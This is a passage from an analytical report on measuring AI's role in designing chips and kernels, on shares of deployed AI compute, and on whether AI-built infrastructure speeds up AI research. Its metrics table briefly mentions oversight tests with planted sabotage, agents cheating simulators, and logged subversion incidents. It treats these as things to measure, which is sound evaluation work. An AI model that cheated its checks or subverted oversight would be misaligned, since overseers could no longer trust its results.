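The graded version avoids the sudden jumps, but it can still mislead. A share of 37 percent could mean that AI did 37 percent of the work on every chip, or all the work on 37 percent of the chips.

Anthropic's figures show how much depends on the threshold. They use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates how far AI automates each of more than 60 research tasks, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's statement that, as of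 August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. About a quarter of that work would therefore count as done primarily by AI if the threshold is level 4, and more than 90 percent if it is level 3.

An analyst could divide these ratings by 5 and use them as aᵢ, but this assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, which the scale does not guarantee. Epoch AI also calls its ratings quite subjective.

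### Layers that multiply

Suppose people design a chip without AI, and kernels written by experts run a model on it at 40 units of work per second. AI-written kernels then raise the speed to 60. By authorship, people made the hardware and AI made the new kernels. By the counterfactual test, AI accounts for a third of the output (20 of 60 units), although the kernels could do nothing without the chip. The weight wᵢ doesn't change, because it depends on the chip's peak speed.

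AI's contribution is harder to measure when it improves both layers. Suppose AI-designed circuits make the chip 1.2 times as fast and AI-written kernels make the model 1.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Without the circuits, the speedup would fall to 1.5, a loss of 17 percent. Without the kernels, it would fall to 1.2, a loss of 33 percent. These losses add up to 50 percent, but removing both improvements would reduce speed by only 44 percent, because each adds more speed when the other is present. Adding the separate losses therefore counts some of AI's contribution twice. Logarithms avoid this, since log 1.2 and log 1.5 add up to log 1.8. This method gives the circuits 31 percent of the credit and the kernels 69 percent.

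Yes-or-no labels are harder to combine. If a system counts when any one layer passes, a single AI-written kernel could qualify a system built on a human-designed GPU as "AI-designed". If every layer has to pass, hardly anything would count, since people still choose the architecture of nearly all commercial accelerators. Reporting separate shares for hardware and software is clearer.

### Are most chips machine-designed already?

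The classical EDA objection is stronger than it first appears, because ordinary design software passes three of the four tests and fails only on decisions. It passes on authorship and labour because programs produce nearly every netlist and layout, and no team could place millions of gates by hand. It passes on the counterfactual because modern chips couldn't exist without it.

One option is to define AI as software that learns from data. *QiMeng* (2025), a paper on automating processor design, contrasts early EDA tools, which followed predefined rules and Boolean logic, with later data-driven ones. But it says that most of the AI tools improve the existing design flow without changing it. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) likewise says the potential lies in combining AI techniques with traditional tools.

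Whether a method involves learning is an awkward test for AI design. A language model wrote Magellan's inlining rule, but the rule is ordinary C++ that an engineer can read. Simulated annealing involves no learning, yet it often produced shorter wires than AlphaChip.

A better distinction is how much of the design the input leaves open. A synthesis tool receives complete RTL and has to preserve its behaviour, so whoever wrote the RTL decided what the chip does. An agent given a short brief has to decide everything the brief leaves out. By this standard AlphaChip is closer to classical software than to Design Conductor, because it decides where macros go but not what they compute.

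*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* has a scale, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, that roughly follows this distinction. Simulated annealing and logic synthesis are at level 1. At level 2, AI offers suggestions but can't carry them out. At level 3, it carries out tasks while a person monitors, and at level 4 it runs the whole flow and the person only defines the intent.

The other tests can still work if AI's contribution is measured against classical software instead of unaided human work. The baseline also needs a fixed date. Chip companies already use learned optimisers such as DSO.ai on production chips. If analysts add such tools to the baseline as they become standard, AI's measured contribution will shrink towards zero even as its use becomes universal. AI companies' safety rules offer a precedent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI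 threshold defined relative to its researchers' 2024 baseline and an Anthropic threshold that refers to the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024.

### Metrics that could supply the scores

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI automates AI research and how well people oversee it. The table adapts them to chips and kernels. The data and ways to cheat it lists come partly from Chan and colleagues and partly from extending their points to hardware.

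| Metric | Data needed for chips and kernels | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Test circuits and kernels with expert baselines | Train on the tests or pick a weak baseline |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | The same block and tools for every team | Choose tasks that suit one kind of team |
| 3. Tests of oversight with planted sabotage | A copy of the design flow and an agent told to plant bugs | Plant only obvious bugs |
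| 4. Misalignment tests | Tasks in which an agent could cheat its simulator | Train the model on the tests |
| 5. Compute needed for a fixed result | The same model run on old and new software | Leave the old software badly tuned |
| 6. Staff surveys | Engineers' estimates of AI's help | Choose flattering questions |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | A form at the architecture choice, RTL freeze and tape-out | Name whoever approved as the decider |
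| 8. Researchers' use of time | Tracking software on engineers' computers | Label reviewing AI's work as design |
| 9. Defects in AI's output | Bug logs that mark AI-written RTL and kernels | Define "defect" narrowly |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Logs of agents' actions on real projects | Look less closely |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Staff records by role, including contractors | Move work to an outside firm |
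| 12. Uses of compute | Cluster jobs tagged by purpose | Tag agents' jobs as simulation |
| 13. Compute's share of R&D spending | Project accounts | Move costs between categories |
| 14. Permission lists | Rules on what agents may do without approval | Require approvals that nobody reads |

Metrics 3, 4, 9 and 10 mainly concern whether people can catch mistakes. Most of the others could help with one of the four tests, and the best fit is between metric 7 and the decisions test. Chip companies already hold formal reviews before expensive steps such as tape-out, so adding a form would take little extra work. But Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

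Surveys and time tracking provide evidence about labour, but survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. A company could get a higher labour score by asking about speed instead of value.

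Trials are the natural source for counterfactual scores. They are practical for kernels, which take hours or weeks to write, but not for whole chips. There is no separate metric for authorship, but a company has to label AI-written code before it can track defects in that code, and the same labels would show how much of the code AI wrote.

Compute's share of spending transfers badly. Chan and colleagues define it as

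compute costs / total R&D spending × 100

Rising automation should increase compute's share of project spending, because compute takes over work that people were paid to do, but the share can also change for other reasons. Suppose a chip project spends $60 million on compute, $120 million on staff and $20 million on everything else, which makes compute's share 30 percent. If the first version fails and the company pays $50 million for new masks and other repairs, the share drops to 24 percent, though agents did as much as before. Simulation and synthesis also use a lot of compute, so a bigger cluster for classical EDA would raise the share without any AI.

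Headcount is also unreliable. Broadcom and Celestica did part of the work on Jalapeño, so counting only OpenAI's staff would understate the size of the team that built the chip. Chan and colleagues add that headcount may rise before full automation, because AI can make the remaining human work more valuable.

Companies may have reasons to understate or overstate these numbers. Chan and colleagues worry that AI companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A chip company that wants to impress investors has an incentive to overstate it. Outside checks would help with both problems.

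Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Bodkin and colleagues add that no one has said what value of such a metric should trigger action. Measures of deployed compute lag further behind, because new chips are slow to reach the market and then join a fleet of older ones. Even if AI passed all four tests on every design begun today, AI-designed chips would remain a small share of deployed hardware for years.

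## How much of today's compute would count?

Machine-learning tools probably shaped some part of the chips that supplied more than 80 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. For about 45 percent of that compute, the chip's designer has said which part. AI did not make most of the design decisions for any of it. The chip counts behind these figures are rough, but the share that counts as AI-designed depends much more on the test used than on errors in the counts.

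### The chips in use

No company or agency publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, estimates the total from company accounts, analysts' reports and occasional disclosures. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, the unit of peak 8-bit speed introduced in the previous section.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different way of estimating chip numbers for each designer. For Nvidia, Epoch uses remarks on earnings calls to split the company's reported revenue among chip models, then divides by estimated prices (between $22,000 and $35,000 for an H100 or H200, depending on the year). Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch works from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, including roughly $13 billion from custom accelerators, of which Google probably paid about $12 billion. Epoch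 divides Google's spending by the price of each TPU, which it estimates from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies on the company's statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

These are estimates of chips sold, and chips can go unused for months until a data center is ready for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use, that about 16 million were in operation. Under that assumption, the chips in use at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September. Adding up the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* through September, with Trainium2 reduced to match Amazon's later disclosure, gives the following.

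| Designer | In use at the end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.66 | 66.8% | Split between chip generations |
| Google | 2.80 | 17.5% | Price and mix of TPU models |
| AMD | 1.02 | 6.4% | AI chip revenue not reported separately |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 5.7% | Number of chips older than Trainium2 |
| Huawei | 0.58 | 3.6% | Fourfold disagreement among estimates for 2025 |
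| Total | 15.96 | 100% | |

The decimals are only there to help readers follow the sums. For a single chip in a single quarter, the top of Epoch's 90 percent range is usually about twice the bottom, although errors partly cancel in the totals. The total looks sound. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and adding those brings sales to 20.5 million, close to Epoch's figure.

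Epoch AI has substantially revised its estimates for individual chip designers. According to its *Changelog*, it raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 percent in January 2026 and cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March. Epoch also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and several startups' chips, which it thinks make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute.

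### What the designers have documented

Almost everything known about AI's part in these chips comes from the companies that designed them, or from suppliers with something to sell.

| Chip family | In use at the end of 2025 (millions) | Stated use of AI in the design | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 generation | 0.32 | No public figure | Any account of learned tools |
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.62 | Nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits | The circuits' share of the chip |
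| Nvidia Blackwell | 5.71 | No count like Hopper's | Whether it reuses Hopper's circuits |
| TPU v4 and v4i | 0.04 | Outside Google's block counts | Any account of learned tools |
| TPU v5e, v5p and v6e (Trillium) | 2.64 | AlphaChip layouts for some blocks | The blocks' share of the chip |
| TPU v7 | 0.12 | Outside Google's block counts | Whether AlphaChip laid out any blocks |
| TPU 8t and 8i | 0 | "Designed in partnership with Google DeepMind" | What DeepMind did |
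| AMD Instinct | 1.02 | AI-rewritten blocks, in later designs only | Which products will contain them |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 0.92 | No public figure | Any account of learned tools |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.58 | No public figure | Any account of learned tools |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 0 | Smaller arithmetic circuits in two units | Those circuits' share of the chip |

Hopper's 13,000 AI-designed circuits are a tiny part of the chip. If each had 10,000 transistors, which is generous for a 64-bit adder, together they would have 130 million, or about 0.16 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Nvidia has not said how much faster or cooler the circuits made the whole chip.

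AlphaChip's contribution to the TPU is larger. Google DeepMind reports how many blocks AlphaChip laid out in v5e, v5p and Trillium, and says the system provided more of the floorplan in each generation, with shorter wires on average than the placements of Google's physical design team. The block counts don't show how much of the chip those blocks cover. AlphaChip's results in Google's tests don't show this either, because Google may not have manufactured every layout that did well. Credit is also hard to assign because Epoch describes Broadcom as handling the TPU's physical design while Google designs the architecture. The finished layout is therefore the joint work of AlphaChip, engineers at Google and Broadcom, and conventional software, in proportions that no one has published.

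Google has said less about its newer TPUs. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat wrote that Google designed the 8t and 8i with DeepMind to handle demanding workloads and adapt to changes in model architecture. DeepMind might have contributed layouts, advice on what future models will need, or both. AlphaEvolve's simplified arithmetic circuit went into a TPU that Google described in 2025 only as upcoming. AlphaChip also laid out parts of Google's Axion processors, which are the host processors for the eighth-generation TPUs, but these are excluded from H100-equivalents, which count only accelerators.

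Synopsys' figure of more than 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai can't be converted into a share of compute. Each tape-out is one design, which may be for a phone or a car, and the company may make a thousand copies of it or a million. The share of compute in use that was designed with help from DSO.ai would be 36 percent if one of those designs was Blackwell, and zero if none was an accelerator. A count of tape-outs with Cadence's Cerebrus would have the same problem unless it included the names of the chips.

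According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom told investors in September 2026 that it had started shipping Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, and OpenAI plans its first deployments for the end of the year.

### The share under three tests

The loose test counts a chip if a learned tool shaped any part of it. Hopper and three generations of TPU pass, according to their designers. We can only infer that Blackwell and TPU v7 pass. Chip companies reuse most of their RTL, so Blackwell probably contains some of Hopper's AI-designed circuits, and Google had little reason to drop AlphaChip after using it in three consecutive generations.

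The middle test counts a chip only if its designer has stated which part of the layout or logic came from a learned tool, which excludes Blackwell and v7. The strict test counts a chip only if AI made most of the design decisions.

| Test | Chips that pass | Sum (millions) | Share of 15.96 million | Share without the most doubtful chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Hopper, Blackwell, TPU v5e to v7 | 4.62 + 5.71 + 2.64 + 0.12 = 13.09 | 82% | 46% without Blackwell |
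| Middle | Hopper, TPU v5e to v6e | 4.62 + 2.64 = 7.26 | 45% | 17% without Hopper |
| Strict | None | 0 | 0% | – |

The loose result could also be too low. The share would be 98 percent if AMD, Amazon and Huawei used a learned tool anywhere in designing their chips, which is plausible given the number of tape-outs Synopsys reports. A test that nearly every chip passes is not much use, except to show that AI help with chip design is now common.

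The middle result depends on Hopper, and it is hard to defend counting all of Hopper because of 0.16 percent of its transistors. The graded version of the share, in which each chip counts only in proportion to AI's part in it, avoids this. Nobody knows the proportion for TPUs, so suppose that AlphaChip laid out half of each one. The sum is then

4.62 × 0.0016 + 2.64 × 0.5 = 1.33 million

or 8 percent of the compute in use. That is still generous, since AlphaChip places only the macros.

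No chip comes close to passing the strict test. Agents did most of the design work for the VerCore and Frostbite processors, but both exist only in simulation. Jalapeño would fail because people chose its architecture. Even if it were counted, the share of compute that passes would barely change. If each Jalapeño counted as 2.3 H100s, as a seventh-generation TPU does, OpenAI would have to install about 140,000 of them to reach 1 percent of the compute in use in late 2026.

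Errors in Epoch's counts affect the results less than these judgments do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the compute of all Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Using the low or high end of that range changes the share for AlphaChip's TPUs from 17 percent to 14 or 19 percent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. Using Huang's numbers lowers the middle result from 45 to about 42 percent, while dropping Hopper lowers it by 29 points.

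### Why the documented share fell in 2026

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's work, says that the peak capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, when Blackwell made up half of it. Epoch's quarterly figures put sales up to mid-2025 at 12.2 million H100-equivalents, so the total a year later was about 32 million. With a one-quarter delay between sale and use, those chips were in use by about the end of September 2026.

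Nvidia had almost stopped selling Hopper by late 2025, apart from possible exports to China, and Google was replacing v6e with v7. The chips that pass the middle test therefore add up to about 8 million H100-equivalents, and their share of the total fell from 45 percent to about 25 percent in nine months. The share fell because companies bought newer chips, about which the designers have published less. There is no sign that anyone used less AI in design. If Nvidia gave a count of AI-designed circuits in Blackwell, as it did for Hopper, the share would rise to about 75 percent.

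The share also depends on how compute is measured. Epoch's second measure, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. It assumes that each request has about 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory and the links between chips count as well as arithmetic. A GB300, a version of Blackwell, scores eight times as high as an H200 on this index, although its peak speed is only about two and a half times as high. By this measure, Blackwell accounts for 73 percent of the world's capacity and TPU v7 for 14 percent. That leaves at most 13 percent for Hopper, the older TPUs and every other chip, so the middle test gives less than 13 percent. The index ignores software quality, and when Epoch checked its estimates with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

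### How quickly the share can change

New chips can quickly make up most of the total because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate and no chips are retired, chips sold up to a year ago provide 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of all the computing power sold to date, and chips sold in the past 12 months provide the other 60 percent. The measured growth of 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 puts the share from the past 12 months at 62 percent.

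The same reasoning gives the share of a new design t years after it goes on sale. If the design takes a fraction m of all sales from the first day,

share = m × (1 − 2.5^(−t))

| Time on sale | All sales, growth 2.5× a year | 10% of sales, growth 2.5× | All sales, growth 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 6 months | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| 9 months | 50% | 5% | 26% |
| 12 months | 60% | 6% | 33% |
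| 24 months | 84% | 8% | 56% |

Nvidia, for example, began selling Blackwell chips in volume in the last quarter of 2024, and seven quarters later they made up half of all the compute sold to date. If they had accounted for every sale in that period, their share would have been 80 percent, so they must have accounted for roughly 62 percent of the compute sold during it.

Ignoring retirements makes little difference. If every chip retired after four years, the share sold in the past 12 months would rise only from 60 to 62 percent, because companies sold so few chips four years ago. The growth rate matters more. Epoch's estimate at the start of 2026, 3.3-fold a year, would make the share 70 percent. Newer data suggest that growth may have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

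Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in compute to 2 million H100s. That is more compute than all the v6e chips Google had bought by September 2025. If Google published AlphaChip's block counts for its current TPUs, that quarter's shipments alone could raise the documented share by up to 6 percentage points.

Getting a new chip to its first sale is the slowest step. Jalapeño took about a year and a half from the first RTL to the first shipments, which was fast. The blocks that OpenAI's models rewrote for AMD are in designs that have not yet reached customers in volume. If a company asked agents to choose the architecture of a new accelerator in December 2026, and development took 18 months, the fast end of the industry's usual 18 to 36, the chip would go on sale in mid-2028. It would make up half of the compute in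 use by early 2029 only if nobody bought any other chips after its release. If it made up 10 percent of sales, its share of the compute in use would never pass 10 percent. AI may shorten the design stage, but manufacturing, testing and installation would still take months.

### Compute that runs AI-written code

Software can spread much faster because an operator can install a new kernel on chips that are already running. The share of compute that runs AI-written kernels is the sum, over all operators, of

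operator's share of compute × fraction of its chips' running time spent in AI-written kernels

Epoch's data give rough values for the first term. Almost nobody publishes the second.

Google comes closest. Its kernel that uses AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule takes up about 5 percent of Gemini's training time, by the calculation from Google's own speed-up figures. Epoch estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute and guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of it. Even if DeepMind did nothing but train Gemini, the kernel would account for

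0.25 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.6 percent

of the world's compute. And AlphaEvolve wrote only the tile-size rule, not the rest of the kernel. This is a figure for one piece of software that Google disclosed in 2025, so the true share is surely higher now. Meta runs agent-written kernels in production too, as does OpenAI's team on Jalapeño, but neither has said what fraction of its running time they take.

A looser test would count any compute that runs kernels tuned with the help of a learned model. Google's tile-size autotuner relies on such a model, and if it were used on all of Google's TPUs, it would cover up to 17.5 percent of the compute in use at the end of 2025. MLGO and Magellan's inlining rules don't increase this share because they affect programs that run mostly on ordinary processors.

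Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Google had about 5 million. If these four leading AI companies replaced every kernel with an AI-written one, they alone would account for at most 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or 45 percent. The real ceiling is lower because Anthropic rents TPUs that Google owns, so those chips are counted twice. If AI-written kernels took up half of the four companies' running time, the share would be at most 22 percent.

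Most other operators use standard libraries, and Nvidia writes the most important ones. Nvidia's GPUs supply about two-thirds of the compute in use, so one AI-written matrix multiplication kernel in its library could soon affect more compute than all the custom kernels at Google and OpenAI. An estimate that counts AI-written software would depend most on whether the library already contains such code.

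A proper estimate would need a profile from each large operator showing which kernels take up its chips' time, and a record of who or what wrote each kernel. Operators already collect profiles to find slow code. Authorship records are harder to get because an engineer may edit an agent's kernel many times before it goes into use, and a library's users see only the finished version.

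## Does AI-designed infrastructure speed up AI itself?

AI-designed infrastructure probably does speed up AI development, but most of the gains companies have disclosed are small compared with the gains from buying more chips. The speed-up would come from a feedback loop. A better model writes faster kernels or helps design a better chip, the company gets more computation for the same money and power, and it spends some of that computation on the next model. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, an OpenAI post, argues that progress compounds fastest when models, software and chips improve together. The post includes test results for Jalapeño but no measurement of the loop.

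### How long each route takes

Of the infrastructure AI helps design, software speeds up AI soonest because it runs on chips that are already installed. OpenAI's models took about 40 hours to bring one Jalapeño attention kernel close to the chip's theoretical limit. A new chip takes far longer, even with a design stage as short as Jalapeño's.

| Stage | Jalapeño's dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | February to November 2025 | 9 months |
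| Manufacture of the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Testing, up to the first shipments | May to September 2026 | 4 months |
| Installation | September to the end of 2026 (planned) | 3 months |

OpenAI's engineers used GPT‑o3 mini at the start of the project, and that model will be nearly two years old when the chip goes into service. In the same 22 months, a team that improves its kernels every two weeks could do so more than 40 times, each time with the newest model.

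Suppose AI cuts the design stage from 24 months, the top of the old range for such projects, to the nine months Jalapeño took. Manufacture, testing and installation still take 13 months. Once the chip is in use, it needs at least another nine months to make up half of the world's compute, even if it accounts for all chip sales.

| Design stage | Months until the first chips are in use | Months until the chip is half of all compute |
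|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 37 | 46 |
| 9 months | 22 | 31 |
| No time at all | 13 | 22 |

The design stage becomes 2.7 times as fast, but the cycle up to first use shortens by only 41 percent, and the longer cycle by 33 percent. Amdahl's law, applied to the months in a cycle instead of a program's running time, implies that speeding up design further would help little unless the factory and the data center speed up too.

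A shorter cycle also doesn't necessarily lead to more frequent chip releases. Companies start on the next chip before the last one ships, and Friar says OpenAI's future generations are already under way. A company with three overlapping projects could release a chip every year even if each took three years. Faster design would mainly help such a company by letting it suit each chip to more recent models.

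### The case that the loop compounds

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and code for existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more factories. Kernels, compilers and schedulers belong to the software loop, while learned layouts and circuits belong to the chip-technology loop.

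In the Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the software loop could accelerate progress even if the number of chips never grew. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more research.

Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes about 5.3 months and each later one is shorter. If r is 0.7, the second takes about 8.1 months and each later one is longer. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

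Eth and Davidson compare past software gains with the growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that r is probably above 1. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. But researchers also had more and more compute for their experiments in those years, so some of the gain came from hardware. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of compute and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need.

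The argument applies fully only once AI can do all of the research. It also covers far more than infrastructure, since new training methods count as software, as kernels do.

Investment partly drives the chip-production loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. It could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would put large sums into making more. The number of AI chips produced already doubles roughly every year. But turning investment into a working chip factory takes years, which makes this the slowest of the three loops.

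### What could hold it back

AI companies may lack compute for experiments more than they lack ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, from early 2025, quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. The article very roughly splits a lab's compute into 60 percent for customers, 30 percent for training the next model and 10 percent for experiments. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they take compute away from the experiments needed to test their ideas. According to the article, a lab should therefore run one only if its ideas are better than those of the best human researchers.

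This limits what AI researchers can add, but it makes better infrastructure more valuable. A faster kernel lets researchers run more experiments with the same resources.

Design work cannot remove the physical limits on how many AI chips a company can make and run. Factories can process only so many silicon wafers, each accelerator needs stacks of fast memory that few companies make, a packaging plant has to join the memory to the processor, and the data center needs power. A company might have enough wafers for 110,000 chips, enough memory and packaging for 100,000, and enough power for 90,000. A new design that uses 10 percent less power would let it run 100,000 chips. A design that uses half the power would also let it run only 100,000, because it has no memory or packaging for more. Better design helps most when it saves whatever is scarcest, which may change from year to year.

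The speedup from better kernels is also limited. Even a perfect version of the Jalapeño attention kernel would be only about 12 percent faster than OpenAI's, unless it used a different algorithm.

### How large the gains have been

If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a 1 percent gain in efficiency is equivalent to about four days of growth.

Their effect on research can be estimated too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

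pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. The last column below shows the formula's result if each gain covered all of a company's research compute, which is a generous assumption.

| Improvement | Extra compute | Equivalent growth | Faster software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tile sizes for the Gemini training kernel | 1% | 4 days | 0.4% |
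| Google's tile-size autotuner | 2% | 8 days | 0.9% |
| Jalapeño's smaller circuits, if they free 3% of the chip for computing | 3% | 12 days | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT‑OSS kernels, if the improved blocks take half the running time | 29% | 3.3 months | 12% |

The first three are worthwhile because 1 percent of a large training budget is a lot of money, but they are much too small to drive a feedback loop. The fourth, a 29 percent gain, would match the contribution of new chips if AI could repeat it every few months. No company has shown repeated gains of that size on whole models, and OpenAI's kernels were for a new chip, where early improvements are the largest.

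The exponents are uncertain. The Gemini researcher's guess implies an exponent of about 0.7 for compute instead of 0.45, which would raise the first three figures in the last column by about half. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company would need 4.7 times the compute to double the pace of software progress without more labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or plateau. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sides make different assumptions about how research works, so new data may not settle the disagreement. Most of the public data came from what companies chose to release.

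METR's November 2026 report is the most detailed outside look at one company so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

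The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR adds that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. However, the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

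METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for 80 percent of the current acceleration. Staff said that AI mainly assists people and seldom works on its own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

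If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on both software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise four to nine times, which is the square of the software speed-up. Cotra puts the labour increase nearer ten times today, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

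In a July note, a researcher writing for METR (2026) guessed that speeding up researchers by only about 3.5 times would be enough. Self-reports are inconclusive. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But according to the July note, AI's code may be more than twice as long as a person's for the same job.

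Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves 80 percent of the credit for the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't answer this objection, because compute for experiments is budgeted separately.

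In its assessment, METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against the view that scarce compute would soon stop the loop. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it may have missed important ones.

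METR's summary gives no separate figure for chips, kernels or schedulers. Chips can't have contributed much, because no accelerator in wide use during those 12 months was mainly AI-designed. AI-written kernels could have contributed more. If they had given Anthropic 29 percent more research compute, as in the most generous row of the table, software progress would have been 12 percent faster, which is about an eighth of the 2.5-fold software acceleration in the middle of Cotra's range. They would also have given training runs a one-off gain equal to about three months of ordinary compute growth. METR had access to Anthropic's records of compute utilisation and inference efficiency, which could replace this guess with a measurement, but its summary does not include them.

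## Can people check designs they did not make?

People can check much of what AI designs, because most checks on a chip or kernel work the same way no matter who made it or whether anyone can explain it. The checks are strongest when the design replaces one that engineers already trust. They are much weaker when the design is entirely new or when AI also wrote the tests.

On Jalapeño, engineers seem to have understood most of what the models proposed. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not think any of the optimisations were beyond human designers. He said experts would look at one and say "this was on my list", but about 20 other things came before it and would have taken another month. Better models will probably propose more changes that work for reasons nobody on the team can explain, and an engineer can't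 approve such a change just by reading it.

Engineers can still run the usual checks on a design they did not make. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI used the standard sign-off software before Jalapeño's tape-out "because you want to make sure those results are good and correct". Ho co-founded 0-In Design Automation, which Optica's *Richard Ho* describes as a pioneer in chip-verification tools.

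### Why 99.99 percent is not enough

Suppose a chip has 100 million gates and each has a 99.99 percent chance of being right. The expected number of wrong gates is

100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000

For an even chance of a chip with no wrong gates, the error rate would have to be about one in 144 million.

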